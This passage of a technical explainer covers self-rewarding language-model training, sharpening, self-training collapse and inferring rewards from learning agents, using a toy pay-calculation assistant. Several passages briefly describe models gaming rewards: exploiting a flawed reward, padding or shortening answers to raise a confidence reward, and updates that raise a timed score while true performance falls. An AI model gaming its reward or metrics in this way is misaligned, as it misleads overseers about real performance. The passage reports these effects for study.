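Delay makes correction harder. After two rounds without evidence the assistant's log-odds are −1.62, and after three they are −3.24. The trainer who prefers 460 nine times in ten contributes a gap of 2.2. Adding that gap to the reward in every later round would correct the error if the trainer started after two rounds, but not after three. After three rounds, the trainer would need to find stronger evidence or change the loop.

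With a fresh start each round, $\lambda$ accumulates, because $L_{\text{next}} = L + \lambda$. Any steady positive $\lambda$ eventually corrects the error, and even 0.1 a round takes the assistant past 50 per cent correct in five rounds. But a steady bias in the wrong direction accumulates too. The trainer who takes a larger total as a good sign contributes −2.2 a round, which would eventually make any assistant in this loop almost always wrong. In the continuing loop, an assistant that was already right more than 90 per cent of the time would withstand that bias.

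Research on real models supports the emphasis on outside evidence. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on unreliable verification, concludes that ways of stabilising self-generated rewards postpone collapse but can't repair a consistently wrong consensus. Occasional external checks closed most of the gap to training on true answers. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and found that researchers had demonstrated more improvement where the checking was stronger. Formal verifiers were the strongest form of checking, and a model's assessment of itself was the weakest.

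### What two answers leave out

Most questions have more than two possible answers, and squaring then favours the most common one, even if it isn't in the majority. Suppose the assistant writes the right total, 460, in 40 per cent of attempts and three different wrong totals in 20 per cent each. Its share of right answers rises to 57 per cent after one round of squaring and 84 per cent after two. Scattered mistakes therefore do much less harm than a mistake the assistant makes consistently.

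The wording of answers also matters, because the loop squares the probability of each sentence, not of each total. Suppose the assistant gives the right total 60 per cent of the time, split evenly between four phrasings, and always states the wrong total in the same words. The share of right answers then falls to 36 per cent after one round and 7 per cent after two.

The toy model also treats each question separately, whereas training a real network on one question changes its answers to others. It assumes unlimited samples, exact optimisation and evidence of constant strength. Some of these simplifications matter a good deal in experiments.

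### A reward made of the learner's own confidence

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a training method that is almost exactly this continuing loop, with a language model acting as its own observer. The model's reward for an answer is the log-probability it assigns to that answer. The Boltzmann formula recovers the same reward at $\tau = 1$, up to a constant for each prompt.

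In each round, the model writes pairs of answers to a set of prompts and calculates the difference in log-probability within each pair. Training then adjusts the model until $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ differs by the same amount between the two answers, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model at the start of the round. The exact solution raises every probability to the power $1 + 1/\beta$ and rescales the results to sum to one. At $\beta = 1$, this is the squaring described above.

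Fu and colleagues' theory is about why repeated rounds might work when a single round doesn't. It uses a quantity $\kappa$, which is one divided by the probability of the model's own most likely answer, averaged over prompts. For the pay assistant this is 1/0.6, or about 1.7. It can be far larger for long answers. If the most likely token never has more than a 90 per cent chance at any of 100 steps, $\kappa$ is at least about 38,000. They prove that in some hard cases any single round fails on a share of prompts that is at least on the order of $\sqrt{\kappa_0 \log|\Pi| / n}$, where $\kappa_0$ is the value of $\kappa$ for the starting model, $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate models and $n$ is the number of samples. A round fails on a prompt if the new model gives its top answer no more than half the time.

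Their main guarantee covers $T$ rounds. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the share of prompts on which the final model gives its top answer a probability of $1 - \delta$ or less is at most of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{cn}} + \sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n}}\;\left(1+\sqrt{nc}\right)^{-(T-1)/2}\right)$$

The constant $c$ is the lowest probability the model assigns to its top answer on any prompt in any round, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the top answer and the runner-up. The term containing $\kappa_0$ shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, so Fu and colleagues conclude that iteration overcomes a poor initial model.

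The guarantee requires that $c$ and $\gamma$ stay above zero throughout, that the set of candidate models contain the exact solution, and that $\beta$ be at most on the order of $1/\sqrt{n}$. With 10,000 samples, that suggests a $\beta$ of around 0.01 and an exponent of around 100. In the two-answer model, a single exact round with that exponent would reduce the right answer's probability from 40 per cent to almost zero.

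The claim about iteration has a further problem. The definition of $c$ includes the starting model, so $\kappa_0$ can never exceed $1/c$. The term that shrinks is therefore never larger than the term that stays, and extra rounds can at most halve the bound. Fu and colleagues also work out the result for linear softmax models, which are a simple class, but say that extending it to full transformers, the networks behind current language models, is an open problem.

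Most importantly for the pay assistant, the bound does not depend on which answer is right. The model succeeds if it ends with nearly all its probability on one answer, even a wrong one. An assistant whose probability on the right answer falls from 40 per cent to 4 per cent now puts 96 per cent on the wrong answer, 510, and so passes the test with $\delta = 0.05$.

Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds don't aim at any external preference. They also present the theory as a safeguard for a flawed model that might otherwise "amplify its own biases through iteration". The theory offers some protection against indecision, but if a bias has already made the wrong answer the most likely one, this update amplifies the bias.

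### Sharpening

Self-rewarding can still improve accuracy, and researchers usually explain this as sharpening. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) use the term for any process that shifts a model towards the answers it is most certain of. They accept that sharpening can't create information the model lacks, but it can make existing knowledge easier to use. A given answer's probability is easy to calculate, while finding the most likely answer can be computationally intractable, so a model may score a good answer highly but rarely produce it.

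One of their methods draws many answers to each prompt, keeps the one with the highest log-probability and trains the model on the kept answers. They prove that the number of samples any such method needs depends, in the worst case, on how likely the top answers are under the starting model. Their measure of this likelihood is the same as $\kappa_0$. Their formal definition of success also concerns only the model's top answer, but they explicitly assume that this answer is useful.

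They checked that assumption on seven models and six tasks. Picking the most likely of 50 sampled answers often beat the standard method of choosing the most likely token at each step. One of the models assigned noticeably higher probability to correct answers to mathematics problems than to incorrect ones.

Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, give an exact condition for when sharpening helps. If a model's probabilities are raised to the power $\alpha$, accuracy on a prompt changes with $\alpha$ at a rate equal to the covariance between correctness and log-probability:

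$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\alpha}[r^*] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\alpha}\left(r^*,\ \log\pi\right)$$

Here $r^*$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With only two answers, the covariance at the start is $p(1-p)L$, which is about −0.10 for the assistant at 40 per cent and +0.10 for the one at 60 per cent. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) addresses the same question using the gap in average log-probability between correct and incorrect answers. For right-or-wrong tasks this gives the same condition, since the covariance is that gap multiplied by $p(1-p)$.

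In their main experiment, Tomihari and Sato used an exponent of 4, equivalent to two rounds of squaring. The score of a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters rose from 51 to 71 per cent on 500 competition problems without further training. As a control, they also sharpened a network with random weights. It assigned higher probabilities to its answers, but none were correct.

An average gain of 20 points can include individual problems that got worse. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a separate copy of a small model on each of 25 mathematics problems for 100 passes, with the average log-probability per token as the reward. The model's preferred answer changed between right and wrong on only three problems. On the other 22, training strengthened the model's existing preference, whether or not it was correct. He and colleagues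 prove a similar result for majority-vote rewards.

Two of the three changes were from wrong to right. In those cases, the answer built from the most likely token at each step was wrong, but the sampled answer with the highest reward was usually correct. So even these corrections mostly relied on the model's existing preference for the better answer as a whole.

A second experiment complicates the two-answer picture. He and colleagues trained the model separately on six problems where its highest-reward answer was mostly wrong. Training reinforced the mistakes on those problems, but the model also learned to solve two problems it hadn't trained on. Both had also gone from wrong to right in the first experiment, so He and colleagues already knew that sharpening could solve them. The result shows that reinforcing errors on some problems can correct errors on others, but not how often this happens.

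Rewarding confidence also has side effects that can't appear in a model with fixed answers. He and colleagues found that when they used the raw probability of an answer as the reward, the learner's answers became too short. Summed log-probabilities have the same bias. Averaging the log-probability over tokens removes the incentive to be short, but their learner then padded its answers with predictable, repetitive text.

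### Getting worse without a faulty reward

In the exact version of the loop, a round of training can't lower the average reward it is meant to maximise. Leaving the policy unchanged incurs no KL penalty, so the optimal policy's average reward must be at least as high as the starting policy's. Practical algorithms lack this guarantee because they follow noisy gradient estimates.

Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve programming problems, with a reward of 1 for code that passed an automatic test and 0 otherwise. The model's success rate rose from 25 to 81 per cent in the first 50 steps, but was close to zero by step 200. This was a single run, but success also rose and then collapsed in shorter runs with several random seeds and two model sizes. The reward itself fell, whereas when a learner exploits a flawed reward, the reward normally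 keeps rising while real performance falls. Lin suggests that training narrowed the model to a few brittle patterns and overwrote its more general programming ability, but the experiments don't isolate that cause.

A KL penalty did not help. After three consecutive stages of 50 steps, the model trained with a fixed penalty scored 8 per cent and the one trained without a penalty scored 22. Lin attributes this to each stage using the damaged model from the previous stage as its reference, so the penalty kept the learner close to that damaged model. The choice of checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training, mattered much more. After 20 more steps, the model scored 81 per cent when training resumed from the step-50 checkpoint and zero when it resumed from step 150. Stopping each stage soon after its peak also helped, raising the final score over ten short stages from about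 12 to 22 per cent.

Accepting only updates that improve a score isn't a complete protection either. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that, if scoring has a time limit, every accepted update can raise the measured score while the true score falls. For example, a slow assistant might be able to solve all ten pay sums in a set but finish only four within the limit. A replacement that quickly solves five but can never solve the rest would score higher. Although every sum is marked correctly, the fault is in the measurement, not the optimiser. The paper's suggested remedy is to repeat the evaluation occasionally with a longer limit.

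Errors can also grow without a reward. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, had a small language model answer 3,000 factual questions, trained it on its own answers and repeated this for five rounds. In theory, the expected change is zero when a model trains on exact samples from its own distribution, much as in the loop with a fresh start and $\beta = \tau$.

The entropy of the model's answers, a measure of how varied its choices are, fell by 60 per cent over four rounds. Accuracy on a separate set of 600 multiple-choice questions barely changed, from 57.3 to 56.7 per cent, but accuracy on the fifth of answers the model was most confident about fell from 87 to 80 per cent. Rescaling the model's probabilities to match the starting model's average entropy could remove much of the overconfidence without any labels, but it generally can't restore the link between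 high confidence and correct answers.

Sumit and colleagues traced most of the narrowing to training on each answer twice, which pulls the model towards one sample. The rest came from a common sampling setting, top-p of 0.95, which samples only from the most likely tokens that together make up 95 per cent of the probability. When they trained on each answer once and turned this setting off, the entropy stayed flat, but they tried that combination with only one random seed.

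The sampling setting has a stronger effect as the model becomes more certain. The sampler had only one possible token at 73 per cent of steps at the start and at 90 per cent by the end. This could make the pay assistant's error permanent. After three rounds of squaring, 510 has a 96 per cent share. If the two answers first differ at a single token, the sampler will discard 460 every time, and a trainer who compares only the assistant's own answers can no longer prefer it.

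## Inferring the reward from how a learner improves

Suppose the pay assistant gave the right total in 40 per cent of attempts last week and gives it in 45 per cent this week. An observer who sees only this week's answers would conclude that it is aiming for $510, because it is still usually wrong, but comparing them with last week's shows that it is moving towards $460. Several research groups have developed methods to infer a reward from changes like this. Most of these methods depend on knowing how the learner changes in response to rewards.

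### What a change in behaviour reveals

*Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) compares an expert with a learner in a very small environment. An agent chooses between two actions, such as pressing one of two buttons on a vending machine. One button usually delivers an apple and the other a banana, but with probability $\epsilon$ the machine delivers the wrong fruit. An observer sees the choices and the fruit, and tries to infer which fruit the agent prefers.

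Suppose the preferred fruit is worth 1 and the other −1, and the agent is a Boltzmann chooser with a temperature of 1. An expert already knows how the machine works. If the machine never errs, the buttons are worth 1 and −1, and the expert presses the better one 88 per cent of the time. With $\epsilon$ at 0.4, the buttons are worth 0.2 and −0.2, and the expert presses the better one only 60 per cent of the time. At 0.5 the buttons are equivalent, so the expert presses them at random and the observer learns nothing about which fruit it prefers.

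A learner that knows nothing about the machine makes its first choice at random. Suppose it gets an apple and takes the reward as its estimate of that button's value. It then presses the same button again with a probability of 73 per cent if it prefers apples and 27 per cent if it prefers bananas. The second press therefore shifts the odds between the two hypotheses by a factor of 2.7. This factor is the same for every $\epsilon$, because the learner reacts to the fruit it received and knows nothing about the button's reliability. With $\epsilon$ at 0.4, two presses by an expert shift the odds by a factor of only 2.2 if they agree, and not at all if they differ.

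When $\epsilon$ is 0.5, the learner is drawing a lesson from pure chance. This mistake reveals its preference, which an expert's behaviour would hide.

Giles and Chan's observer simulates one learner for each candidate reward. After each real trajectory, the observer calculates how likely each simulated learner was to produce it and updates the probability of that learner's candidate reward. Each simulated learner then learns from the same trajectory, using the rewards it would have received under its own candidate.

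Giles and Chan tested this in a world with four states and three actions. They designed four rewards that differed only by shaping, which an observer cannot tell apart by watching a Boltzmann agent that has finished learning. Over 500 trajectories, this stationary agent gave the observer no information about which reward was the true one. When the observer watched a learner whose choices were not too noisy, the observer's probability for the true reward rose to nearly 1. They repeated the experiment only ten times, but the result agrees with the theory.

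The two rewards for Eliza's pay lead to the same policy, but they show why shaping can become visible while a learner improves. The first gives 1 point for a right total, and the second gives 1 point for a correct overtime line and −1 for a wrong total after it. Suppose the learner's value estimates all start at zero, and it has just written a correct overtime line. Under the first reward, a right total earns 1 and the learner becomes more likely to repeat it, while a wrong total earns 0 and changes nothing. Under the second, a right total earns 0 and changes nothing, while a wrong total earns −1 and the learner starts to avoid it.

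The observer can tell them apart only by knowing where the estimates started. If the second learner's estimates for the two totals had started at −1, it would have behaved exactly like the first. So to infer the shaping from watching the learner, the observer has to assume a starting point for the learner's estimates.

An expert sometimes reveals more about the reward than a learner does. In a larger grid, Giles and Chan found that the learner could reveal more when both agents' choices were noisy, but the expert revealed more when their choices were precise. In randomly generated worlds with 16 candidate rewards, each of the learner's trajectories was less informative than an expert's, but 200 of the learner's trajectories together were more informative than 200 of the expert's. The expert repeatedly shows how to do the task well, while the learner's reactions show how it judged each of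 its varied experiences.

### The cost of treating a learner as an expert

An observer needs a model of learning to benefit from this extra information. Giles and Chan tested this in a five-by-five grid with a hole and two reward squares. Each reward square could be worth a whole number of points from 0 to 4, so there were 25 possible rewards and a blind guess had a 4 per cent chance of being right. The learner used Q-learning, a standard method that updates an estimate of each action's value after every trajectory. An observer that treated the learner as a stationary Boltzmann agent assigned the true reward a probability barely above 4 per cent after 181 trajectories.

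The earliest trajectories were the most misleading, and inference improved as the learner approached the behaviour the observer expected. Giles and Chan think this justifies the common practice of letting human demonstrators rehearse before data collection. An observer who made the opposite mistake, treating a stationary agent as a learner, did about as badly and was also little better than chance.

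Getting the details of the learning process wrong did less harm. Giles and Chan varied a parameter between 0 and 1 that controls how much the learner relies on the rewards it receives later in a trajectory rather than on its own estimates of them. When the true value was 0.5, the observer could assume anything from 0 to 0.8 and still give the true reward at least a 20 per cent probability. That is five times better than chance, but it leaves most of the probability on wrong rewards. All these demonstrators were simulated, and people may learn in ways unlike any of the candidate models.

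### Working backwards from an improvement

Simulating a learner for every candidate reward is practical only when there are few candidates. Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from a Learner*, instead calculate a reward directly from two successive policies. In their introductory example, Bob watches Alice learn a Japanese board game from her grandfather. Bob speaks no Japanese and nobody can explain the rules to him, so he wants to work out the aim of the game from Alice's progress and then play better than she does.

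Their basic assumption is that each policy earns a higher return than the last. To turn this into a formula, they assume a specific kind of step called a soft policy improvement. The learner gets a bonus for keeping its choices varied, with a weight $\tau$ that acts as a temperature. It works out the value $Q(s,a)$ of taking each action and then continuing with its old policy $\pi_1$. Its new policy is

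$$\pi_2(a \mid s) \propto \exp\left(\frac{Q(s,a)}{\tau}\right)$$

This resembles the Boltzmann model of an expert, except that $Q$ is the expected return if the learner takes the current action and then follows its old, imperfect policy.

The observer can now run the step in reverse. Taking logarithms gives $Q(s,a) = \tau\log\pi_2(a \mid s) + g(s)$, where $g(s)$ is an unknown number for each state. The reward for an action is its value minus the discounted value of what follows:

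$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s',\,a' \sim \pi_1}\left[Q(s',a') - \tau\log\pi_1(a' \mid s')\right]$$

Substituting the first expression into the second leaves

$$r(s,a) = \tau\log\pi_2(a \mid s) + \gamma\tau\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_1 \,\|\, \pi_2\right)(s')\right] + g(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[g(s')\right]$$

The first two terms depend only on the two policies, the temperature, the discount factor and how the world responds to actions. The terms in $g$ are a form of shaping, so the observer can't determine them but can safely drop them.

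Jacq and colleagues tested the formula in a small grid where the observer knew both policies exactly. The learner's first policy chose actions at random and scored −19.7, and after one soft improvement the learner scored 0.72. An agent trained on the reward inferred from that single improvement scored 5.68, the highest possible score.

They then gave the observer only 1,000 sampled actions after each update and the wrong temperature, 0.7 instead of 0.3. Some of the learners also used algorithms that don't make soft policy improvements.

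| How the learner improved | Observer's score | Learner's best score | Updates observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft policy improvement | 4.68 ± 0.24 | 4.18 | 3 |
| Soft value iteration, a related method | 4.73 ± 0.61 | 3.59 | 20 |
| Q-learning | 3.65 ± 0.78 | 3.99 ± 0.88 | 50 |
| Random steps between chance and the optimal policy | 3.95 ± 0.49 | 1.76 ± 2.64 | 10 |

The observer beat the learner in three cases and roughly matched it in the fourth. This is encouraging, but a good score shows only that the recovered reward leads to good behaviour in the same grid, and the reward could still be wrong.

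In larger environments, fitting the reward to the observed improvements alone gave results that failed to generalise. Jacq and colleagues therefore start from a reward that imitates the learner's last observed trajectory, then adjust it to fit the earlier changes. The starting point reintroduces the expert assumption by treating the learner's final behaviour as if it were optimal, although the later adjustment can correct some of the resulting errors.

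### Working backwards from a gradient step

Learners often get worse before they get better, so Ramponi and colleagues drop the requirement that every policy improve on the last. Their method, LOGEL (Learning Observing a Gradient not-Expert Learner), assumes only that the learner adjusts its policy in the direction that would most quickly increase its expected return. The return can still fall if a step in that direction is too long.

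LOGEL describes the reward as a weighted sum of known features, such as the colour of a square in a grid, and the observer has to find the weights $\omega$. Let $\theta_t$ be the parameters of the learner's policy at step $t$, and let $\psi_t$ be the discounted amount of each feature that this policy is expected to collect. The expected return is then $\omega^\top\psi_t$, and a gradient step with learning rate $\eta_t$ is

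$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta_t\,\nabla_\theta\psi_t\,\omega$$

The matrix $\nabla_\theta\psi_t$ records how a small change in each policy parameter would change the amount of each feature. If the observer knows this matrix, the learning rates and the learner's parameters before and after each step, only $\omega$ is unknown. Writing $\Delta_t$ for the observed change $\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t$, the observer chooses the weights that best explain all $m$ steps:

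$$\min_\omega \sum_{t=1}^{m}\left\|\Delta_t - \eta_t\nabla_\theta\psi_t\,\omega\right\|^2$$

This is an ordinary least-squares problem, the same calculation that fits a line to points. Its solution is

$$\hat\omega = \left(\sum_t \eta_t^2\,\nabla_\theta\psi_t^\top\nabla_\theta\psi_t\right)^{-1}\left(\sum_t \eta_t\,\nabla_\theta\psi_t^\top\Delta_t\right)$$

provided that the steps contain enough variety for the first matrix to have an inverse. If two features always rise and fall together, the observer can't tell which of them the learner is pursuing.

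In practice, the observer has to estimate $\nabla_\theta\psi_t$ from a limited number $n$ of trajectories for each policy. With $d$ policy parameters and $q$ features, Ramponi and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the error in the weights is at most of the order of

$$\frac{M}{\lambda_{\min}}\sqrt{\frac{dq\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(dq)}{m}}+\sqrt{dq}\right)$$

Here $M$ limits the size of the matrices, $\lambda_{\min}$ measures how well the estimated steps separate the features, and $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure. Only the first term in the last bracket shrinks as the observer watches more steps. With $dq = 25$ and everything else fixed, watching 100 steps instead of one reduces the bracket from about 6.8 to 5.2. Collecting 100 times as many trajectories per step reduces the whole bound tenfold.

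The remaining error is a bias that arises because the observer fits the learner's movements to noisy estimates of the gradients. With a single feature, the estimated weight is a sum of products of gradients and movements divided by a sum of squared gradients. Random errors in the gradients tend to cancel in the first sum, but their squares add up in the second, so the estimate is too small. If the noise is as large as the true gradient, the observer recovers about half the true weight however many steps they watch, and only better gradient estimates reduce the bias.

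Ramponi and colleagues saw no sign of this bias in a grid with five types of area, using five short trajectories per step and up to ten steps. But they rescaled both sets of weights before comparing them, which would have hidden the bias if it had shrunk all the weights by the same factor, as in the example with one feature.

The full version of LOGEL also works when the observer sees only trajectories. It first estimates each policy by imitating the actions in its trajectories. It then alternates between estimating the learning rates and the reward weights until both estimates stop changing. A learner with a high learning rate and small rewards takes the same steps as one with a low learning rate and large rewards, so the observer can recover the weights only relative to each other.

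LOGEL recovered the weights in the grid from four kinds of learner, including three that did not use policy gradients. In two simulated robot tasks, Ramponi and colleagues used only steps 10 to 20 of the learner's training, because the first steps were too noisy. The recovered reward worked well for a hopping robot but led to slower learning for a reaching arm. Jacq and colleagues' method did not recover an effective reward for the hopping robot.

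Even when LOGEL works from trajectories alone, they must be grouped by the version of the policy that produced them. Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, remove this requirement. They put consecutive trajectories into bundles, fit one policy to each bundle, and treat the difference between neighbouring policies as the learner's movement. They then train a neural network to learn a reward that would explain these movements, so nobody has to choose the features by hand. But they still assume that the learner makes gradient updates and that the observer knows its learning rate.

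A larger bundle gives more data for each policy but mixes together more versions of the learner. If successive policies differ by at most $\varepsilon$ and each trajectory has $T$ actions, the expected squared error from a bundle of $B$ trajectories is at most

$$\frac{4\gamma(B-1)\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} + \frac{4\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{BT} + 2\varepsilon^2(B-1)^2$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies. The middle term falls as the bundle grows, while the other two rise. For the settings in their experiment, 15 trajectories per bundle and a discount factor of 0.999, the bound says very little. Its first term is above 1, the largest error possible, unless successive policies differ by less than about 0.00002.

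The method did better in practice than the bound suggests. Sivakumar and colleagues trained a learner for 5,000 episodes in a seven-by-seven grid. A new agent trained on the recovered reward scored 57.8, against 57.5 for the original learner. The first 750 episodes were enough to recover the rough shape of the reward. Guessing the wrong size for the learner's neural network sometimes made no difference, but the new agent scored only 46.9 when the observer's network had 32 hidden units and the learner's had 16.

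### Options the learner rarely tries

The most precise results concern a simpler problem called a multi-armed bandit. A learner repeatedly chooses among several options, each with an unknown average reward, and sees a noisy reward after every choice. The observer sees only the choices. A good learner has low regret, which is the total reward it loses by not always choosing the best option.

Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, prove a limit on what any observer can infer. Suppose the learner tries option $i$ an average of $\mathbb{E}[n_i]$ times. For every problem in a broad class, there is another that the observer can't reliably tell apart from it. In at least one of the two, the expected error in the estimated reward of option $i$ is no less than

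$$\frac{1}{16}\min\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[n_i]}},\,1\right)$$

The limit holds even if the observer knows the learner's algorithm and the reward of the best option. It would also hold if the observer could see the learner's rewards, because a few noisy rewards don't contain enough information.

A typical low-regret learner tries an inferior option only rarely, on the order of $\log T$ times over $T$ rounds. To halve the bound on the error of its estimate, an observer needs to see four times as many tries, which takes about $T^4$ rounds. If the first estimate took 1,000 rounds, the more precise one would take a trillion.

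Guo and colleagues also give methods that come close to this limit. One is for a learner that tries all remaining options in turn and drops an option when its average reward trails the best by twice a margin of error, which is $\sqrt{2\log T/n}$ after $n$ tries. The observer can't see the averages, but can see when the learner drops an option and calculate the margin at that moment. If $T$ is 10,000, the gap must be about 0.61 for an option dropped after 200 tries and about 0.30 for one dropped after 800. The observer can therefore use the timing to estimate how much worse an option is, whereas an expert's choices would show only that it is worse.

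This does not work for every good learner. One that explores at random for a fixed period and then sticks with whatever looked best has low enough regret to count as learning successfully. But the timing of its choices doesn't depend on the rewards, so the observer can see which option looked best but not by how much.

Both results matter for early errors. An option that looks bad at first gets few tries, so its estimated reward stays uncertain. Suppose a trainer approves the answer 460 in 70 per cent of cases and 510 in 50 per cent. If the assistant tries 460 only four times, there is a 35 per cent chance that the trainer approves at most two of those answers, which would make 460 look no better than 510. If the assistant learns hastily, it might then abandon 460 permanently. The observer would see it give up the right answer and would see no later behaviour to correct the impression that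 460 was worse.

Experiments show the same pattern. In Guo and colleagues' simulations with four options, the options furthest behind the best were the hardest to estimate because the learner tried them least. When Sivakumar and colleagues trained their reward network ten times, the estimates varied most for squares the learner had seldom visited. More exploration would help in both cases, but it would reduce the learner's reward.

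### Recovering what the learner believes

A learner that has abandoned 460 after four unlucky tries is acting on a false belief about 460's reward. An observer can try to recover that belief instead of the true reward. Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, argue that a learner's beliefs govern its behaviour, and that without further information its actions can reveal only its beliefs about rewards. Guo and colleagues' limit doesn't apply to recovering these beliefs, because the observer doesn't have to make up for the learner's lack of data.

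Petriconi and colleagues consider learners that choose at random, but favour options that look good or that they know little about. A well-known example is Thompson sampling, in which the learner draws a plausible value for each option from its current beliefs and picks the highest. The probabilities that result have no simple formula, so Petriconi and colleagues use a close approximation. Let $b_a$ be the learner's estimate of option $a$'s reward and $u_a$ its uncertainty about that estimate. The probability of choosing the option is

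$$q_a = v\left(\frac{b_a-\kappa}{u_a}\right)$$

where $v$ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1, such as the cumulative normal distribution, and $\kappa$ is a number that makes the probabilities sum to one.

The observer can reverse this formula. Applying the inverse function gives $b_a = u_a v^{-1}(q_a) + \kappa$. Since $\kappa$ is the same for every option, it disappears when the observer subtracts one estimate from another. The believed gap between the most frequently chosen option, marked with a star, and option $a$ is therefore

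$$b_* - b_a = u_*\,v^{-1}(q_*) - u_a\,v^{-1}(q_a)$$

The observer can calculate the uncertainties from how many times the learner has tried each option, if the observer knows how uncertain the learner was at the start and how noisy the rewards are.

Suppose the pay assistant is a learner of this kind and chooses 510 with a probability of 60 per cent and 460 with a probability of 40 per cent. Let the initial uncertainty and the noise both have a variance of 1. After 99 tries of 510 and 24 of 460, the uncertainties are 0.1 and 0.2. With the normal distribution as $v$, the formula gives a believed gap of 0.08 in favour of 510. If the assistant has tried 460 only three times, its uncertainty about 460 is 0.5 and the believed gap is 0.15. The choice probabilities are the same in both cases, but in the second the assistant's estimate of 460 is lower relative to 510, and it keeps trying 460 mainly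 because its uncertainty about 460 is high.

The calculation becomes unreliable when a probability is close to 0 or 1. Mistaking 40 per cent for 41 per cent changes $v^{-1}(q)$ by 0.03, but mistaking 0.1 per cent for 1.1 per cent changes it by 0.80. Petriconi and colleagues therefore use only rounds in which the learner picks an option other than its usual favourite, and in which both that option and the favourite have a probability above some threshold. A higher threshold makes the estimates more stable but leaves fewer usable rounds. As the learner settles on one option, the share of usable rounds falls towards zero.

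The observer also has to estimate the learner's choice probabilities, because a single choice per round doesn't reveal them. One solution is to watch a learner that updates only after a batch of choices, and count how often it picks each option in the batch. With four options, 20,000 rounds and batches of 1,000, the guarantee at 95 per cent confidence allows an error of 6.4 percentage points in each probability, so it covers only thresholds above about 13 per cent. Larger batches make the estimates more accurate but slow down the learning.

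In simulations with exact probabilities and the correct formula, Petriconi and colleagues recovered the believed gaps perfectly. When they applied the formula to other kinds of learner, or used the wrong function for $v$, the errors remained moderate. But they included only simulated runs in which the learner's probabilities were close enough to the assumed ones for the theory to apply. In one test with eight options, only three of 100 runs qualified. Their main error measure is also an average over all rounds, with unusable rounds counted as zero, so it can fall because fewer rounds are usable. They warn against interpreting the low errors with eight options as a success.

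A wrong assumption about the learner's initial uncertainty harmed inference most early in training, and the effect faded as the learner gathered data. This is a problem for the observer because the early rounds, when the learner is still exploring, are also the most informative.

Whether beliefs or true rewards are more useful depends on the purpose. An auditor who wants to know why the assistant keeps writing 510 needs to know its beliefs. Someone who plans to train on the result needs to know whether those beliefs are true, and the assistant's choices can't be used to determine that. If the assistant has misjudged 460, the new reward will contain the same mistake, even if its beliefs are recovered perfectly.

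### How much the observer must know about learning

Each of these methods needs a model of the learner. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer who knows only that the learner succeeds in the long run, meaning that its average regret per round shrinks to zero. This observer can identify good actions by assuming that the learner's latest action is the best one. The total loss from following this guess is at most 1 more than the learner's own regret.

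But the observer can't recover the size of the rewards. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that for any method of inference, there is some successful learner for which the average error never shrinks. For example, a learner that explores at random for a fixed period would behave the same way whether the best option was slightly or vastly better than the others.

They get a more positive result under stronger assumptions, namely that the learner is a Boltzmann chooser of known temperature, that its estimates converge on the true reward, and that the observer knows the sum of all the options' rewards. The observer can then calculate rewards from how often the learner has chosen each option so far, and the average error shrinks to zero. In worlds with many states, their error measure gives less weight to states that the learner seldom visited. They defend this because the observer has little data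 on those states, but the overall error can then be low even if the estimates are poor for whatever the learner abandoned early. A pay assistant that always misreads "1.2 times" wouldn't meet these assumptions, because its estimates never converge on the true reward.

The pay assistant's progress from 40 to 45 per cent shows how much the inferred reward depends on the assumed learning rule. The table gives the reward gap in favour of 460 that different observers would infer, with the temperature, learning rate and penalty coefficient all set to 1.

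| What the observer assumes | Inferred gap in favour of 460 |
|---|---|
| The assistant is now a finished Boltzmann chooser | −0.20 |
| It has made one soft policy improvement | −0.20 |
| It has made one gradient step | +0.85 |
| It has finished a round of training with a KL penalty, starting from last week's version | +0.20 |

The first two observers conclude that the assistant wants the wrong total. They agree because a whole answer counts as one action here and nothing follows it. A soft policy improvement would then take the learner to its final policy in a single step, so the formula doesn't depend on last week's answers. A learner that improves gradually violates this assumption, and its remaining errors look like preferences. The third observer notes that the log-odds of a right answer rose by 0.205, and that one gradient step raises them by the gap times $p(1-p)$, which is 0.24 here.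 The last two observers agree on the direction but not on the size.

Engineers who train language models know the update rule and can save copies of the model during training. But the learners in this section's experiments were far simpler, and in most of the grid and robot tasks the reward came from the environment rather than a fallible trainer.

A learner's behaviour can also change for reasons unrelated to any outside reward. In the continuing loop from the previous section, the assistant's share of right answers fell from 40 to 31 per cent in one round without any new evidence. An observer who compared the two versions and correctly allowed for the KL penalty would infer a reward gap of 0.41 in favour of 510. That gap comes only from the assistant's original habit, which the loop had turned into a reward. Similarly, an observer who mistook the narrowing of Sumit and colleagues' self-trained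 model for an improvement would infer a preference that nobody had tried to teach.

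## How the trainer's blind spots enter preference data

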